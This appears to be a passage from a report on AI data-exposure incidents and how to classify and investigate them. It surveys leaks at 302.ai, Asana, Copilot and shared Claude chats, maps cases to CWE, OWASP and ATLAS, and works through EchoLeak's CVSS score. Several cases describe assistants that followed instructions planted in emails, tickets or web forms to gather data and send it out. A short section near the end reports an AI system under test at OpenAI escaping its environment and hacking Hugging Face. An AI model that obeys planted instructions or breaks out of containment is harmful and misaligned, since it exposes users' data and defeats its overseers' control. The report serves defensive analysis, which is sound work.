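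Some of the logs came from companies, including a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Even if the manufacturer had secured its own website perfectly, it could still have exposed its customers through 302.ai, a supplier they had probably never heard of.

Cybernews found the bucket on 2 August, told 302.ai on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. The files were public for up to 37 days after the discovery and for an unknown time before it. Cybernews says it has no evidence that criminals copied anything, but it was investigating from outside the company. 302.ai could check its storage logs, if it kept any, but had not answered Cybernews's request for comment when the article appeared.

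### How stored chats add to an exposure

A mistake like 302.ai's exposes everything the company has kept. If a support chatbot's operator deletes conversations after 30 days, a public bucket exposes a month of complaints instead of every complaint since the chatbot launched, which can include those from people who stopped being customers years ago.

302.ai's logs recorded the model used, the time and the cost along with the conversations, which suggests they served partly as billing records. Billing requires those details but not the conversations. Cybernews doesn't report how old the logs were, so it is unclear how much a shorter retention period would have helped.

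A company that deletes chats and keeps no copy can't tell a customer what a stranger might have read. Records of who opened which file are usually less sensitive than the files themselves and more useful for finding out whether anyone read them.

### Asana's connector and the wall between customers

On 1 May 2025, Asana released a connector that let other companies' AI tools read its customers' tasks and projects. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to outside services.

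In a notice quoted by the security firm UpGuard, Asana told customers that it discovered "the bug in our code" on 4 June and immediately took the connector offline. Lyons, a reporter at The Register, dates the shutdown from 5 June, and the difference may be due to time zones. The bug appears to have been there since the first release, so it could have exposed data for about five weeks. Asana notified customers on 16 June, and the connector was back online on 17 June, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025).

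Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). UpGuard says Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the connector. The 1,000 are therefore probably the companies that used the connector, and the number whose data somebody else saw could be much lower.

Tenant isolation, the separation between customers, failed. Asana has confirmed that the cause was in its own code, but Lyons notes that its incident report gives no details of the error. Such a failure can occur even when an application checks permissions. For example, a server might save recent answers to avoid repeating searches. A manager at a brewery asks which projects are late, and the server checks her permissions, finds the answer and stores it under the text of her question. If the developers forgot to store the customer's name with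 it, a manager at a rival brewery who asks the same question gets the first brewery's list. This example is hypothetical, and Asana may have made a different mistake.

The exposed data was limited to what the connector's user had permission to see, such as tasks, comments and uploaded files. That reduced the amount exposed, but a finance director's permissions, for example, can cover a great deal. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* says the flaw gave users no broader rights within their own organisations, which is a weak reassurance because the exposed data came from other organisations.

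Asana asked customers to search their logs and their AI tools' output for information that wasn't theirs, and to report it. The request made sense because any leaked data would have ended up in the recipients' tools, but it relied on them to notice the data and report it honestly. An AI tool can include another company's deadline in a summary without showing its source, and the summary may stay in a chat history that Asana can't search or delete.

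### A label, a policy and a permission in Copilot

Suppose a personnel manager emails the company's lawyer about a planned redundancy. Three separate controls apply to that message.

| Control | What it determines | What happened in the Copilot case |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox permission | Which people can open the message | It worked, according to Microsoft |
| Sensitivity label | How the company classifies the message, such as "Confidential" | The label was in place |
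| Data-loss prevention (DLP) policy | What software may do with messages that carry the label | Copilot ignored it in two folders |

Labelling content may do little by itself to keep Copilot from using it. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that labelled content excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. A company that wants to keep labelled emails out of Copilot Chat also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) policy for Copilot.

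That policy failed in early 2026. In service notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not seem to be affected. Copilot could therefore have summarised the manager's sent copy of the redundancy email, but would not have summarised the copy in the lawyer's inbox. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test because it routinely holds confidential messages.

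The site's author tested the policy after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. Copilot may therefore reveal that a confidential message exists even when the policy works.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) gives that report date as when the fault "first appeared". Office365ITPros asks whether the fault had always existed or was introduced by a later change, so it may have lasted much longer than a month.

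Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible because Copilot searches with its user's permissions, and the messages in a user's own Sent Items and Drafts folders are usually ones they wrote. Intelligibberish's claim that Copilot gave the summaries to "anyone who asked" is therefore wrong, unless "anyone" means people who could already open the mailbox.

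Intelligibberish makes a stronger point when it objects that Microsoft's statement doesn't address why companies use these labels. The manager was always allowed to read her own email. Her employer had set the policy to control what the software did with it, perhaps because Copilot stores its answers in the user's chat history, or because an attacker who hides an instruction in another email can steal only what Copilot retrieves. That policy failed, and Microsoft's statement covers only the mailbox permission, which worked.

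DLP policies also work only if software can read the label. Microsoft extended this blocking in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to labelled files in all storage locations, including a user's own device, according to a separate notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*. Before that change, whether a policy protected a document could depend on where someone had saved it.

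### Shared Claude conversations in search results

Claude users can create a link to a snapshot of a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it without logging in. On 25 and 26 July 2026, Reddit users found that a search limited to the web address Claude uses for shared chats returned long lists of these conversations. *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a report of more than 200 conversations. WIRED found that Bing still showed "about 612 results" after Google had stopped listing the chats.

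Kumari writes in *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises* that the conversations reportedly included company documents, employee performance reviews and API keys. Artifacts, which are documents and small applications made with Claude, also appeared in Google search results. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes business plans, diagrams of cloud systems and plans for a clinical trial, but Axios could not immediately verify who had made them or whether the information was genuine.

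#### Blocking crawlers and forbidding indexing

A search engine uses a program called a crawler to open web pages, and keeps an index of the pages it can show in results. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to open certain pages. They can also tell search engines not to list a page by putting a "noindex" instruction in the page or sending one along with it.

Anthropic used robots.txt to keep crawlers away from shared chats. But if someone posts a link to a chat on a public forum, Google can find the address there and list it without opening the chat. A noindex instruction would prevent the listing, but Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains that the crawler has to open the page to see the instruction. Noindex therefore doesn't work on a page that robots.txt blocks.

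Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had used noindex. WIRED checked a sample of the pages and found no such tag. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports finding the instruction on 27 July in a header, which is information a server sends with a page. It says a consultant had reported the same conflict between noindex and robots.txt a day earlier. WIRED may have looked only at the pages' code. Search Engine Journal couldn't establish whether the header was there when Google first listed the chats, but Google could not have read it while robots.txt blocked its crawler.

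Neither instruction controls access. In *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, Nolan (2026) reports that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them, even after Google stopped showing the results. Mishcon de Reya adds that people had already archived and circulated copies.

#### Users or the platform

Anthropic put the responsibility on users. It said people choose whether to share a conversation, nobody can guess the links, and it doesn't give search engines lists of them. A chat would therefore appear in search results only if someone had posted its link where a crawler could find it. Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, summarises this position as "it's not their problem". Google said website owners control whether search engines can index their pages.

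Ravindra Baviskar of the security company Sophos told Kumari that the problem was "a design and default settings failure, not user error", because users can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about. Anthropic's instructions at the time support his view. A 28 July copy of *Share and unshare chats* said that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat but didn't mention search engines. Many people would take "anyone with the link" to mean only the colleague they had sent it to.

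Forbes (2025) had already reported the same problem the previous September, when Google had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations, according to a report Kumari cites. One user Forbes traced said they had never posted their work-related conversation online, according to the blog Pixel Envy. Anthropic's explanation could still be right, because someone who received the link could have posted it.

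Users chose to put their conversations on pages that required no login, so they or their employers bear some responsibility for what those pages contained. But Anthropic seems mostly to blame for making those pages searchable. It had tried to keep crawlers away, which shows that it didn't want the chats in search results, and it had known for ten months that its method didn't always work.

Anthropic says on its current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, that every shared chat now carries a noindex instruction, and it advises users to treat a public link as public. The instruction will work only if Anthropic has also stopped blocking crawlers from those pages, and it doesn't say on the help page whether it has.

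Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans already prevented users from sharing chats publicly, so the work conversations in the search results probably came from personal accounts, whose settings employers did not control. Snapshots leave out uploaded files and the raw data that connectors fetch, but they include Claude's answers. Forbes found answers that quoted private documents, so a shared chat could reveal a contract's most important terms without including the contract.

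### Which of these were breaches

Each law sets its own test for when a company must notify people. If a breach means that someone unauthorised reached the data, 302.ai had one even if nobody misused the data, because Cybernews's researchers read some of its customers' chats.

Strangers also read the shared Claude conversations, but the users had granted that access, perhaps without understanding it. Baviskar distinguishes the case from a conventional breach because nobody attacked or exploited anything, which is fair to Anthropic. An employer could reasonably see it differently if a manager shared a chat about an employee's performance, since neither the employer nor the employee had agreed to publish it.

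OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), an AI-generated assessment, calls the harm "realized, not just potential" because the chats exposed private keys and login details. That description is reasonable for medical details that strangers have read, but the owner of an exposed key may be able to replace it before anyone uses it.

Asana's case is harder to judge because there is no public confirmation that any customer saw another's data. A breach still seems likely, because about 1,000 companies used Asana's connector over five weeks and it could have returned another company's data in answer to a routine question, whereas someone had to search for 302.ai's bucket. Recipients may not have noticed what they received, so the lack of known misuse is weak evidence against a breach.

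On the published facts, the Copilot summaries went to people who could already open the emails, so the fault was not a breach in this sense. But a law firm that had promised to keep a client's messages away from AI tools may still have broken that promise.

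## How to classify these incidents

A stolen token, a guessed password and an email that misleads a model need different repairs, although journalists describe all of these cases as AI security incidents. Five questions help tell them apart. Which flaw let the actor in? Whose authority did the actor use? What did the model contribute? Did the harm affect confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (whether anyone can alter it without permission) or availability (whether the service works)? And does the evidence show a vulnerability, an exposure or confirmed access?

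In the last column of the table, "vulnerability" is a weaker label than "exposure". It means that someone demonstrated a flaw but did not show that any particular organisation's data was open to outsiders.

| Case | Flaw that let the actor in | Authority used | What the model contributed | Kind of harm | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Default password, then IDOR | A Paradox.ai test account | Nothing; the chatbot had collected the data earlier | Confidentiality | Confirmed access by researchers |
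| Lilli | API without a login, SQL injection | The application's database account | Nothing in the break-in; altered prompts could have changed its answers | Confidentiality, and integrity if CodeWall could write | Vulnerability; only CodeWall reports access to staff data |
| OpenAI forum | Image-decoding bug, then sign-in tokens that opened ChatGPT | Employees' | Codex carried out the researchers' requests | Confidentiality, and integrity in a small way | Confirmed access by researchers |
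| Drift | Break-in at Salesloft, then stolen tokens | Drift's, granted by each customer | Nothing | Confidentiality | Confirmed access by thieves |
| BodySnatcher | Shared secret, email address accepted as proof of identity | The impersonated employee's | An agent made the changes requested | Confidentiality and integrity | Vulnerability |
| ServiceNow ticket | Instruction in a ticket | The administrator's | Followed the instruction and recruited a second agent | Confidentiality and integrity | Vulnerability; ServiceNow calls the behaviour intended |
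| EchoLeak and ReLeak | Instruction in an email | The employee's | Followed the instruction and prepared the data for sending | Mainly confidentiality | Vulnerability |
| ForcedLeak and SalesBleed | Instruction in a web form | The employee's or the agent's | Followed the instruction and prepared the data for sending | Confidentiality, and integrity for false Slack messages | Vulnerability |
| 302.ai | Storage open to the public | None needed | Nothing | Confidentiality | Confirmed access by researchers |
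| Asana | Faulty separation of customers | The connector's | Outside AI tools may have repeated the data | Confidentiality | Exposure |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Policy ignored in two folders | The user's own | Summarised the emails | Confidentiality policy | A failed control, with no known unauthorised reader |
| Shared Claude chats | Public links in search results | None needed | Wrote half of each conversation | Confidentiality | Confirmed access by strangers, on pages users had made public |

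Drift is the only case with a confirmed theft by criminals, and they used ordinary stolen credentials rather than Drift's model. In every case where a model followed a planted instruction, the public evidence shows a vulnerability but not that criminals exploited it. This lack of evidence doesn't mean prompt injection is harmless, because a theft through Copilot would have been hard for the victim to notice.

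These incidents affected availability only during the repairs, and no attacker took a service down. Salesloft kept Drift offline for 11 days, and Asana's connector was unavailable for nearly two weeks.

### Counting access by researchers

In the McHire incident, security researchers Carroll and Curry read the details of five job applicants without their consent. If a classification counts only access by criminals, it will record no confirmed access at McHire, which is wrong from the applicants' point of view. If it counts all access alike, it will treat McHire the same as Drift, where thieves searched the data for passwords to use elsewhere.

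It works better to record separately whether anyone read real data, who read it, and whether they had permission. Permission is often the hardest to establish, as with CodeWall's test of Lilli and Hacktron's test of the OpenAI forum, but whether the researchers had it doesn't change what they accessed.

Researchers who attack a system they set up themselves don't access anyone else's data. Costello created both the restricted ticket and the user who wasn't supposed to see it, so his success proves that the flaw can be exploited but adds no victims to the count. The count should include only people whose data someone read. For McHire that is five people, even though the exposed system held 64 million records. A finder's own report of access should be marked as unconfirmed until the company or a third party verifies it. One example is CodeWall's claim that its agent read staff searches in Lilli.

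### CWE, for the mistake in the product

Several public schemes offer standard labels, each for a different purpose. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, names the mistake that a developer has to correct. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, added in April 2026, lists 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI. The other 13, such as path traversal, missing authorisation and server-side request forgery, are common in AI products but also occur in software without a model. The list omits SQL injection and IDOR, so someone who used it as a checklist would miss the main flaws in Lilli and McHire.

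MITRE's entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, covers products that build prompts in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. This fits direct injection well. For indirect injection, according to a note in the entry, the root cause may be a different weakness, such as building prompts from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. EchoLeak, probably the best-known case of indirect injection, therefore has no obvious single CWE label. CWE-441, the "confused deputy" entry, describes another part of the problem.

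Assigning a CWE label also requires knowing what the mistake was. Salesloft hasn't said how intruders first entered its GitHub account, and Asana hasn't described its coding error, so outsiders can't classify either incident with confidence.

### The three OWASP lists, for deciding what to check first

OWASP ranks broad risks to help developers and security teams set priorities. Its 2025 web list puts broken access control first, injection fifth and authentication failures seventh, according to inkyvoxel's *OWASP Top 10 (2025)*. These categories are too broad to label a particular flaw. MITRE has an entry for broken access control, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, but prohibits using it for real vulnerabilities, because a developer told only that "access control is broken" wouldn't know what to repair.

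OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. Improper output handling fell to tenth place, but Invicti, which sells application security testing, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that this category now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got data out through such automatic fetching.

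OWASP's agentic list, published in December 2025, is for systems in which the model acts. According to Invicti, OWASP now uses the language-model list for the model as a component and the agentic list for the model as an actor with tools and memory, and neither list is complete alone. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as its example of "agent goal hijack", the first category. Other categories cover the abuse of identities and privileges, unexpected code execution, and poisoned memory. The last of these fits the instructions that CoSnitch left in consumer Copilot.

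The ServiceNow ticket attack shows that some categories fit incidents only loosely. The agentic list has a category for insecure communication between agents, but the examples given are spoofed messages. In Costello's test, the message between the agents was genuine, and the problem was that a stranger's ticket had prompted it.

### MITRE ATLAS, for what the attacker did

ATLAS catalogues the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems, and ways to stop them. Defenders use it to plan tests and to check whether they would detect each step of an attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates it monthly and has added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

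According to Cohesity, a data-protection company, the ATLAS number for indirect prompt injection is AML.T0051.001. The October 2025 additions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include collecting data from retrieval databases and exfiltrating data through an agent's tools. The second matches SalesBleed's Slack route, where the agent posted a link that contained the data.

An ATLAS case study may describe a research demonstration rather than a real attack. Zenity Labs describes one, based on its own research, in which an outsider makes Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee false bank details for a supplier. It is useful for planning defences, but a team that counts case studies to estimate how often attacks happen will include demonstrations in its total.

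### One incident, several labels

No official body has classified all of these cases, so most of the labels below are readings of the published facts.

| Case | CWE | OWASP | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Weak credentials (1391), IDOR (639) | Web: authentication failures, broken access control | Valid accounts |
| Lilli | Missing authentication (306), SQL injection (89) | Web: authentication failures, injection | Exploiting a public-facing application |
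| OpenAI forum | Incorrect authorisation (863), for the tokens | Web: broken access control. Agentic: identity and privilege abuse | Exploiting a public-facing application, agent tool invocation |
| Drift | Unknown for the first break-in | Web: supply chain failures, loosely | Valid accounts |
| BodySnatcher | Hard-coded credentials (798), spoofed identity (290) | Web: authentication failures. Agentic: identity and privilege abuse | Agent tool invocation |
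| ServiceNow ticket | Prompt injection (1427), confused deputy (441) | Language model: prompt injection, excessive agency. Agentic: goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection, agent tool invocation |
| EchoLeak, ForcedLeak | Prompt injection (1427), improper validation of AI output (1426) | Language model: prompt injection, information disclosure, improper output handling. Agentic: goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
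| 302.ai | Files open to outsiders (552) | Web: security misconfiguration | No close match |

EchoLeak needs several labels because Reddy and Gujral describe it as a chain of bypasses, which different teams would have to repair. The people responsible for the model deal with the instruction in the email (CWE-1427), and those who build the chat page deal with the link that the filter missed (CWE-1426). The Microsoft Teams service that fetched the picture may belong to a group that has never worked on Copilot. If Microsoft had filed the whole incident under prompt injection, it could easily have left that service unfixed.

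A single tag can also mislead. *PT-2025-25212* (2025), the entry for EchoLeak in the database of the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, has the tags "command injection" and "RCE" (remote code execution). The "command injection" tag is defensible because CWE lists prompt injection under command injection. But "RCE" is not defensible, at least according to the published account, in which the attacker's email made Copilot write a link and did not run a program.

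### How EchoLeak gets 9.3

CVSS turns a set of yes-or-no and high-or-low judgements, called a vector, into a score from 0 to 10. The table explains each part of the CVSS 3.1 vector that Positive Technologies gives for EchoLeak.

| Part of the vector | Meaning for EchoLeak | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | The attack works over a network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | It needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
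| UI:N | The victim need not do anything | 0.85 |
| S:C | The harm spreads beyond the flawed component ("changed" scope) | Selects the formula |
| C:H | High loss of confidentiality | 0.56 |
| I:L | Low loss of integrity | 0.22 |
| A:N | No loss of availability | 0 |

The first four values give exploitability, which measures how easy the attack is:

> 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three values combine into one figure for the harm:

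> 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope is changed, the impact is:

> 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.72

When the scope is changed, CVSS adds the exploitability and impact scores and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result here is just under 9.3, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, giving a "critical" score of 9.3.

If the scope were unchanged, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.6568, or 4.22, and the total would not be multiplied by 1.08. The score would be slightly over 8.1, which rounds up to 8.2. The flaw would then be rated "high" instead of "critical", only because the scorer had placed Copilot and the mailbox it reads under one security authority instead of two. Either view is arguable for products that Microsoft sells together.

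The user interaction entry is also debatable. EchoLeak's vector has "none", yet the attack doesn't happen until the employee asks Copilot a question. Changing that entry to "required" would also lower the score to 8.2, and changing both entries would lower it to 7.1. The newer CVSS 4.0 has a middle value, "passive", for users who unwittingly set off an attack through ordinary use. This seems to describe zero-click attacks on assistants better.

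Scorers seem to have struggled with these same choices on later Copilot flaws. Microsoft raised its score for ReLeak's code interpreter flaw from 7.4 to 8.6. For a flaw with changed scope, a high loss of confidentiality and no other impact, the formula gives 7.4 if the attack needs user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. With scope unchanged, the same two cases give 6.5 and 7.5, which match the scores SearchLeak received from Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database. If the scorers did make these choices, the click accounts for only about one point of the gap between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3, and the rest comes from different judgements about scope and integrity, although both attacks sent the contents of a mailbox through a Microsoft service.

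### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how often a model follows a planted instruction. If a model does so one time in twenty, an attacker who emails 50 employees, each of whom then asks a relevant question, has about a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A flaw that works once in ten thousand attempts could have the same CVSS vector, even though it would be a much smaller problem.

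The rate can also change after scoring. In *CWE-1427*, MITRE advises testers to run the same test several times because models don't always give the same answer, and to test again whenever a product gets a new model. A hosted assistant's score can go out of date without any visible change to the product.

The CVSS base score also doesn't reflect how much data the victim can reach. Confidentiality loss can be rated "High" for both a warehouse worker with a few shift emails and a finance director with every contract. A company can adjust CVSS for how much confidentiality matters to it, but it has to work out for itself whose account would do the most damage if exposed. The base score also doesn't show whether anyone has used the flaw. OWASP has a separate scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, and Invicti says the 2026 language-model list includes a mapping to it.

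### Why some flaws have no CVE number

A CVE number lets everyone who runs a product refer to the same flaw and check whether they have the repaired version, which works well for installed software. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue. The record names the affected versions, so administrators can check whether theirs is one of them.

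A CVE record for SalesBleed would not have helped customers get the repaired version, because customers of a hosted service don't install updates. By contrast, an aggregator's list, *CWE-1427*, includes CVE entries for Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes Extension, an add-on that developers install. A CVE record for Lilli would have been even less useful than one for SalesBleed, since McKinsey ran the only copy.

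Hosting alone can't explain why some flaws have no CVE number, because flaws in Copilot, which is also hosted, have them. Large suppliers generally assign the numbers for their own products, so whether a flaw gets one depends largely on the supplier's policy. Customers may have nothing to install, but they still need to know which weeks of logs to search, and that may be harder to find out without a CVE number.

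Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether to assign a CVE number. The supplier may deny that there is a flaw, as ServiceNow did with the ticket attack, which leaves no acknowledged flaw to number. A CVE record also normally defines the limits of a flaw, and these are hard to establish when a model that refuses the instructions in one planted email may later follow a reworded version.

Whether a flaw has a numbered record is a poor indicator of how serious it is. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, includes a November 2026 record for OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden instructions to logged-in users. SalesBleed, which could send a company's customer list to a stranger, has no record.

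These gaps distort statistics built on public records. For the 2026 language-model list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Invicti. Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

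OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer working attacks reach a public database. That may be part of the reason, but the databases would undercount prompt injection even if nobody had defended against it, because they leave out flaws like SalesBleed and may file others under broader labels, as happened with EchoLeak. CIRCL lists only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, about two years after the entry was added to the catalogue. These vulnerabilities are also not necessarily incidents, since a vulnerability record shows that a flaw existed, not that it harmed anyone.

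### AI incident or application failure

The OECD monitor classifies McHire as an AI incident. The monitor's explanation is machine-written, and the OECD says it does not represent the organisation's official views. According to that explanation, a recruiting chatbot is an AI system, it collected sensitive personal data, and a security flaw allowed unauthorised access to that data. The system's role in collecting and storing the data was "central", so the event counts as an incident rather than a hazard (something that could lead to harm) or background information.

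This reasoning would classify too many events as AI incidents. By the same argument, a burglary at a clinic would be an AI incident if a chatbot had booked the appointments. If Olivia had been a plain web form, the missing ownership check would have exposed the same records. The entry also supports the label "incident" partly by citing "potential harm to millions" and risks of identity theft, which are reasons to call something a hazard. The actual harm was that two researchers read five people's details.

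The opposing readings of the Lilli incident come from two companies that sell security products. D'Angelo argues that it was an application-security failure and that the AI affected only how far the damage could spread. In his words, "the model became the interface to a compromised application". Traefik's *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026) agrees about the entry point but says the incident is "not a data breach story", because an attacker who could rewrite the system prompts could corrupt the advice McKinsey gives its clients.

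D'Angelo and Traefik disagree less about the facts than about what to do next. D'Angelo wants companies to audit their API routes, the parts of database commands that come from requests, and the places where they store prompts. Traefik, which sells gateways that inspect traffic, recommends three of them and claims that the first "would have prevented the McKinsey breach entirely" by recognising the SQL injection. That claim is too confident, because D'Angelo cites research by the security firm Claroty in which SQL written in JSON form got past filters of this kind. Requiring a login at the gateway would have been a surer barrier to an outsider. Traefik also expects a gateway that checks the model's answers to catch the effects of a poisoned prompt, but it would not flag an answer that mildly understates the risk of an acquisition.

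A useful test for classifying an incident is whether it could still happen if an ordinary form or search box replaced the model. The McHire, Drift and 302.ai incidents would be unchanged, but EchoLeak couldn't happen, because a search box doesn't carry out instructions it finds in an email. In the Lilli incident, the SQL injection would remain, but there would be no system prompts to rewrite.

The label matters because it influences who investigates and what they look for. If Paradox.ai had treated McHire as an AI problem, it might have tested whether Olivia could be manipulated, which Carroll and Curry had already tried and failed to do. The useful test was to request the record of another restaurant's applicant. With Lilli, a team that saw only an application failure might correct the SQL command and close the endpoints without checking whether anybody had changed the prompts or whether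 past answers were sound. With EchoLeak, such a team might block one image route but leave Copilot able to follow instructions in the next email. MITRE writes in its list of AI-related weaknesses that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities "ultimately result from commonly-occurring weaknesses" found in most software, which supports D'Angelo's view for most cases.

### Two cases outside the boundary

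The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI system OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked into another technology company. The target was Hugging Face. The case belongs with questions about how developers contain the systems they test, because the AI was the attacker and nobody got data out of an enterprise assistant. It was still an AI incident, and it fits the "rogue agents" category in OWASP's agentic list.

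In October 2026 it emerged that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says it could reach salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems but did not confirm that list. Anthropic also said that users' conversations with Claude were not affected. Whether Cathedral had permission is also disputed. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work authorised testing, while TechRadar relays a report that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty rules by not disclosing everything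 it had done.

The victim was an AI company and AI agents carried out the hack, but no assistant's data or permissions were involved. Security researchers quoted in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* attributed the incident to poor basic security practices with outside software, a failure that could have happened at a company that had never used a language model.

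## How to investigate an incident and decide whom to notify

A company has to know what happened before it can classify an incident. It often starts with only an email from a stranger who says its assistant leaks data. It then has to reconstruct events from records that its systems may be deleting every night, sometimes with a legal deadline approaching.

### The order of an investigation

Suppose a travel insurer runs an assistant that reads staff email and claim files. A researcher reports that an email with hidden instructions can make the assistant send policyholders' details to an outside server.

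The insurer should copy the evidence before it changes the system. This means turning off automatic log deletion, then copying the logs, the suspicious email, the search index, and the assistant's memory, settings and system prompt. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making such copies before containment, the stage at which responders stop an attack from spreading. Copying first is especially important for assistants because two of the framework's containment measures, resetting the memory and purging old conversations, could also erase the attacker's instructions.

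The insurer shouldn't leave an attacker's access open while it copies evidence, though. It can revoke a stolen token or block an outside address immediately, since neither step destroys evidence. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) also tell responders to record their actions and protect those records in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell later whether an intruder or a responder changed a setting.

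Next, the insurer looks for the entry point, since somebody else may have used a different one from the one the researcher showed. The insurer should search every mailbox for similar instructions and check for unfamiliar logins, API requests without a token, and connector tokens used from unexpected addresses. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who check other possible targets only superficially may underestimate the incident and let it continue there.

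Suppose the search turns up a similar email that reached a claims handler on 3 March. The investigators rebuild the chain of requests. At 10:14 the handler asked the assistant about a hospital bill. The assistant retrieved the email, followed its instructions, opened 212 claim files and wrote an answer containing the address of a picture on an outside server. Her browser then requested the picture. If every service labels its records with the same session number, the investigators can reliably connect these events. Otherwise, they must match them by time, which is unreliable when forty handlers use the assistant in the same minute.

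The fourth step is to work out how much data could have been exposed. The handler had permission to open 40,000 claim files, the assistant retrieved 212, and the picture's address contained details from three. Only those three people's details are known to have left. Poor logging can force a company to assume a larger theft than occurred. Without a record of the outgoing request, the insurer couldn't have ruled out that details from all 212 files had left. If the retrieval records were also missing, it couldn't have ruled out any of the 40,000.

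The investigators also need to check whether the attacker altered anything. They compare the system prompt, memory, connectors, permissions and user accounts with dated copies from before the attack. If an altered system prompt was in use from 3 to 20 March, they have to review the answers the assistant gave during that period. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) counts decisions influenced by a bad output as part of an incident's "blast radius". The insurer might therefore have to reopen claims it had refused.

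Finally, the investigators record what they can't determine, including the dates and systems affected. A statement such as "We have no retrieval records before 1 January" lets a regulator or customer see which period the findings don't cover.

### What each record can prove

Ordinary web logs show which address a visitor requested and when. If they also include the account and the record number, they may be enough for a case like McHire, because investigators can look for a manager who fetched another restaurant's applicant records. They would reveal little about EchoLeak, in which an employee asked Copilot a normal question, so investigators need further records when an incident involves an assistant.

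| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | What the user asked and what the assistant wrote, including any outside address | That anything requested the address |
| Retrieved documents | Which files and emails entered the model's input | That their contents went any further |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | What the assistant read, changed or sent through other services | Why the model made the call |
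| Identity used | Which account and token the system accepted | That the account's owner was the one using it |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and settings | Which software and instructions were in use at the time | What the model would do if someone asked again |
| Outbound requests and domain-name lookups | That a system tried to contact an outside server, and any data in the address or name | What an encrypted request contained |
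| Session number | Which of the other records belong to one request | Anything about a service that doesn't record it |

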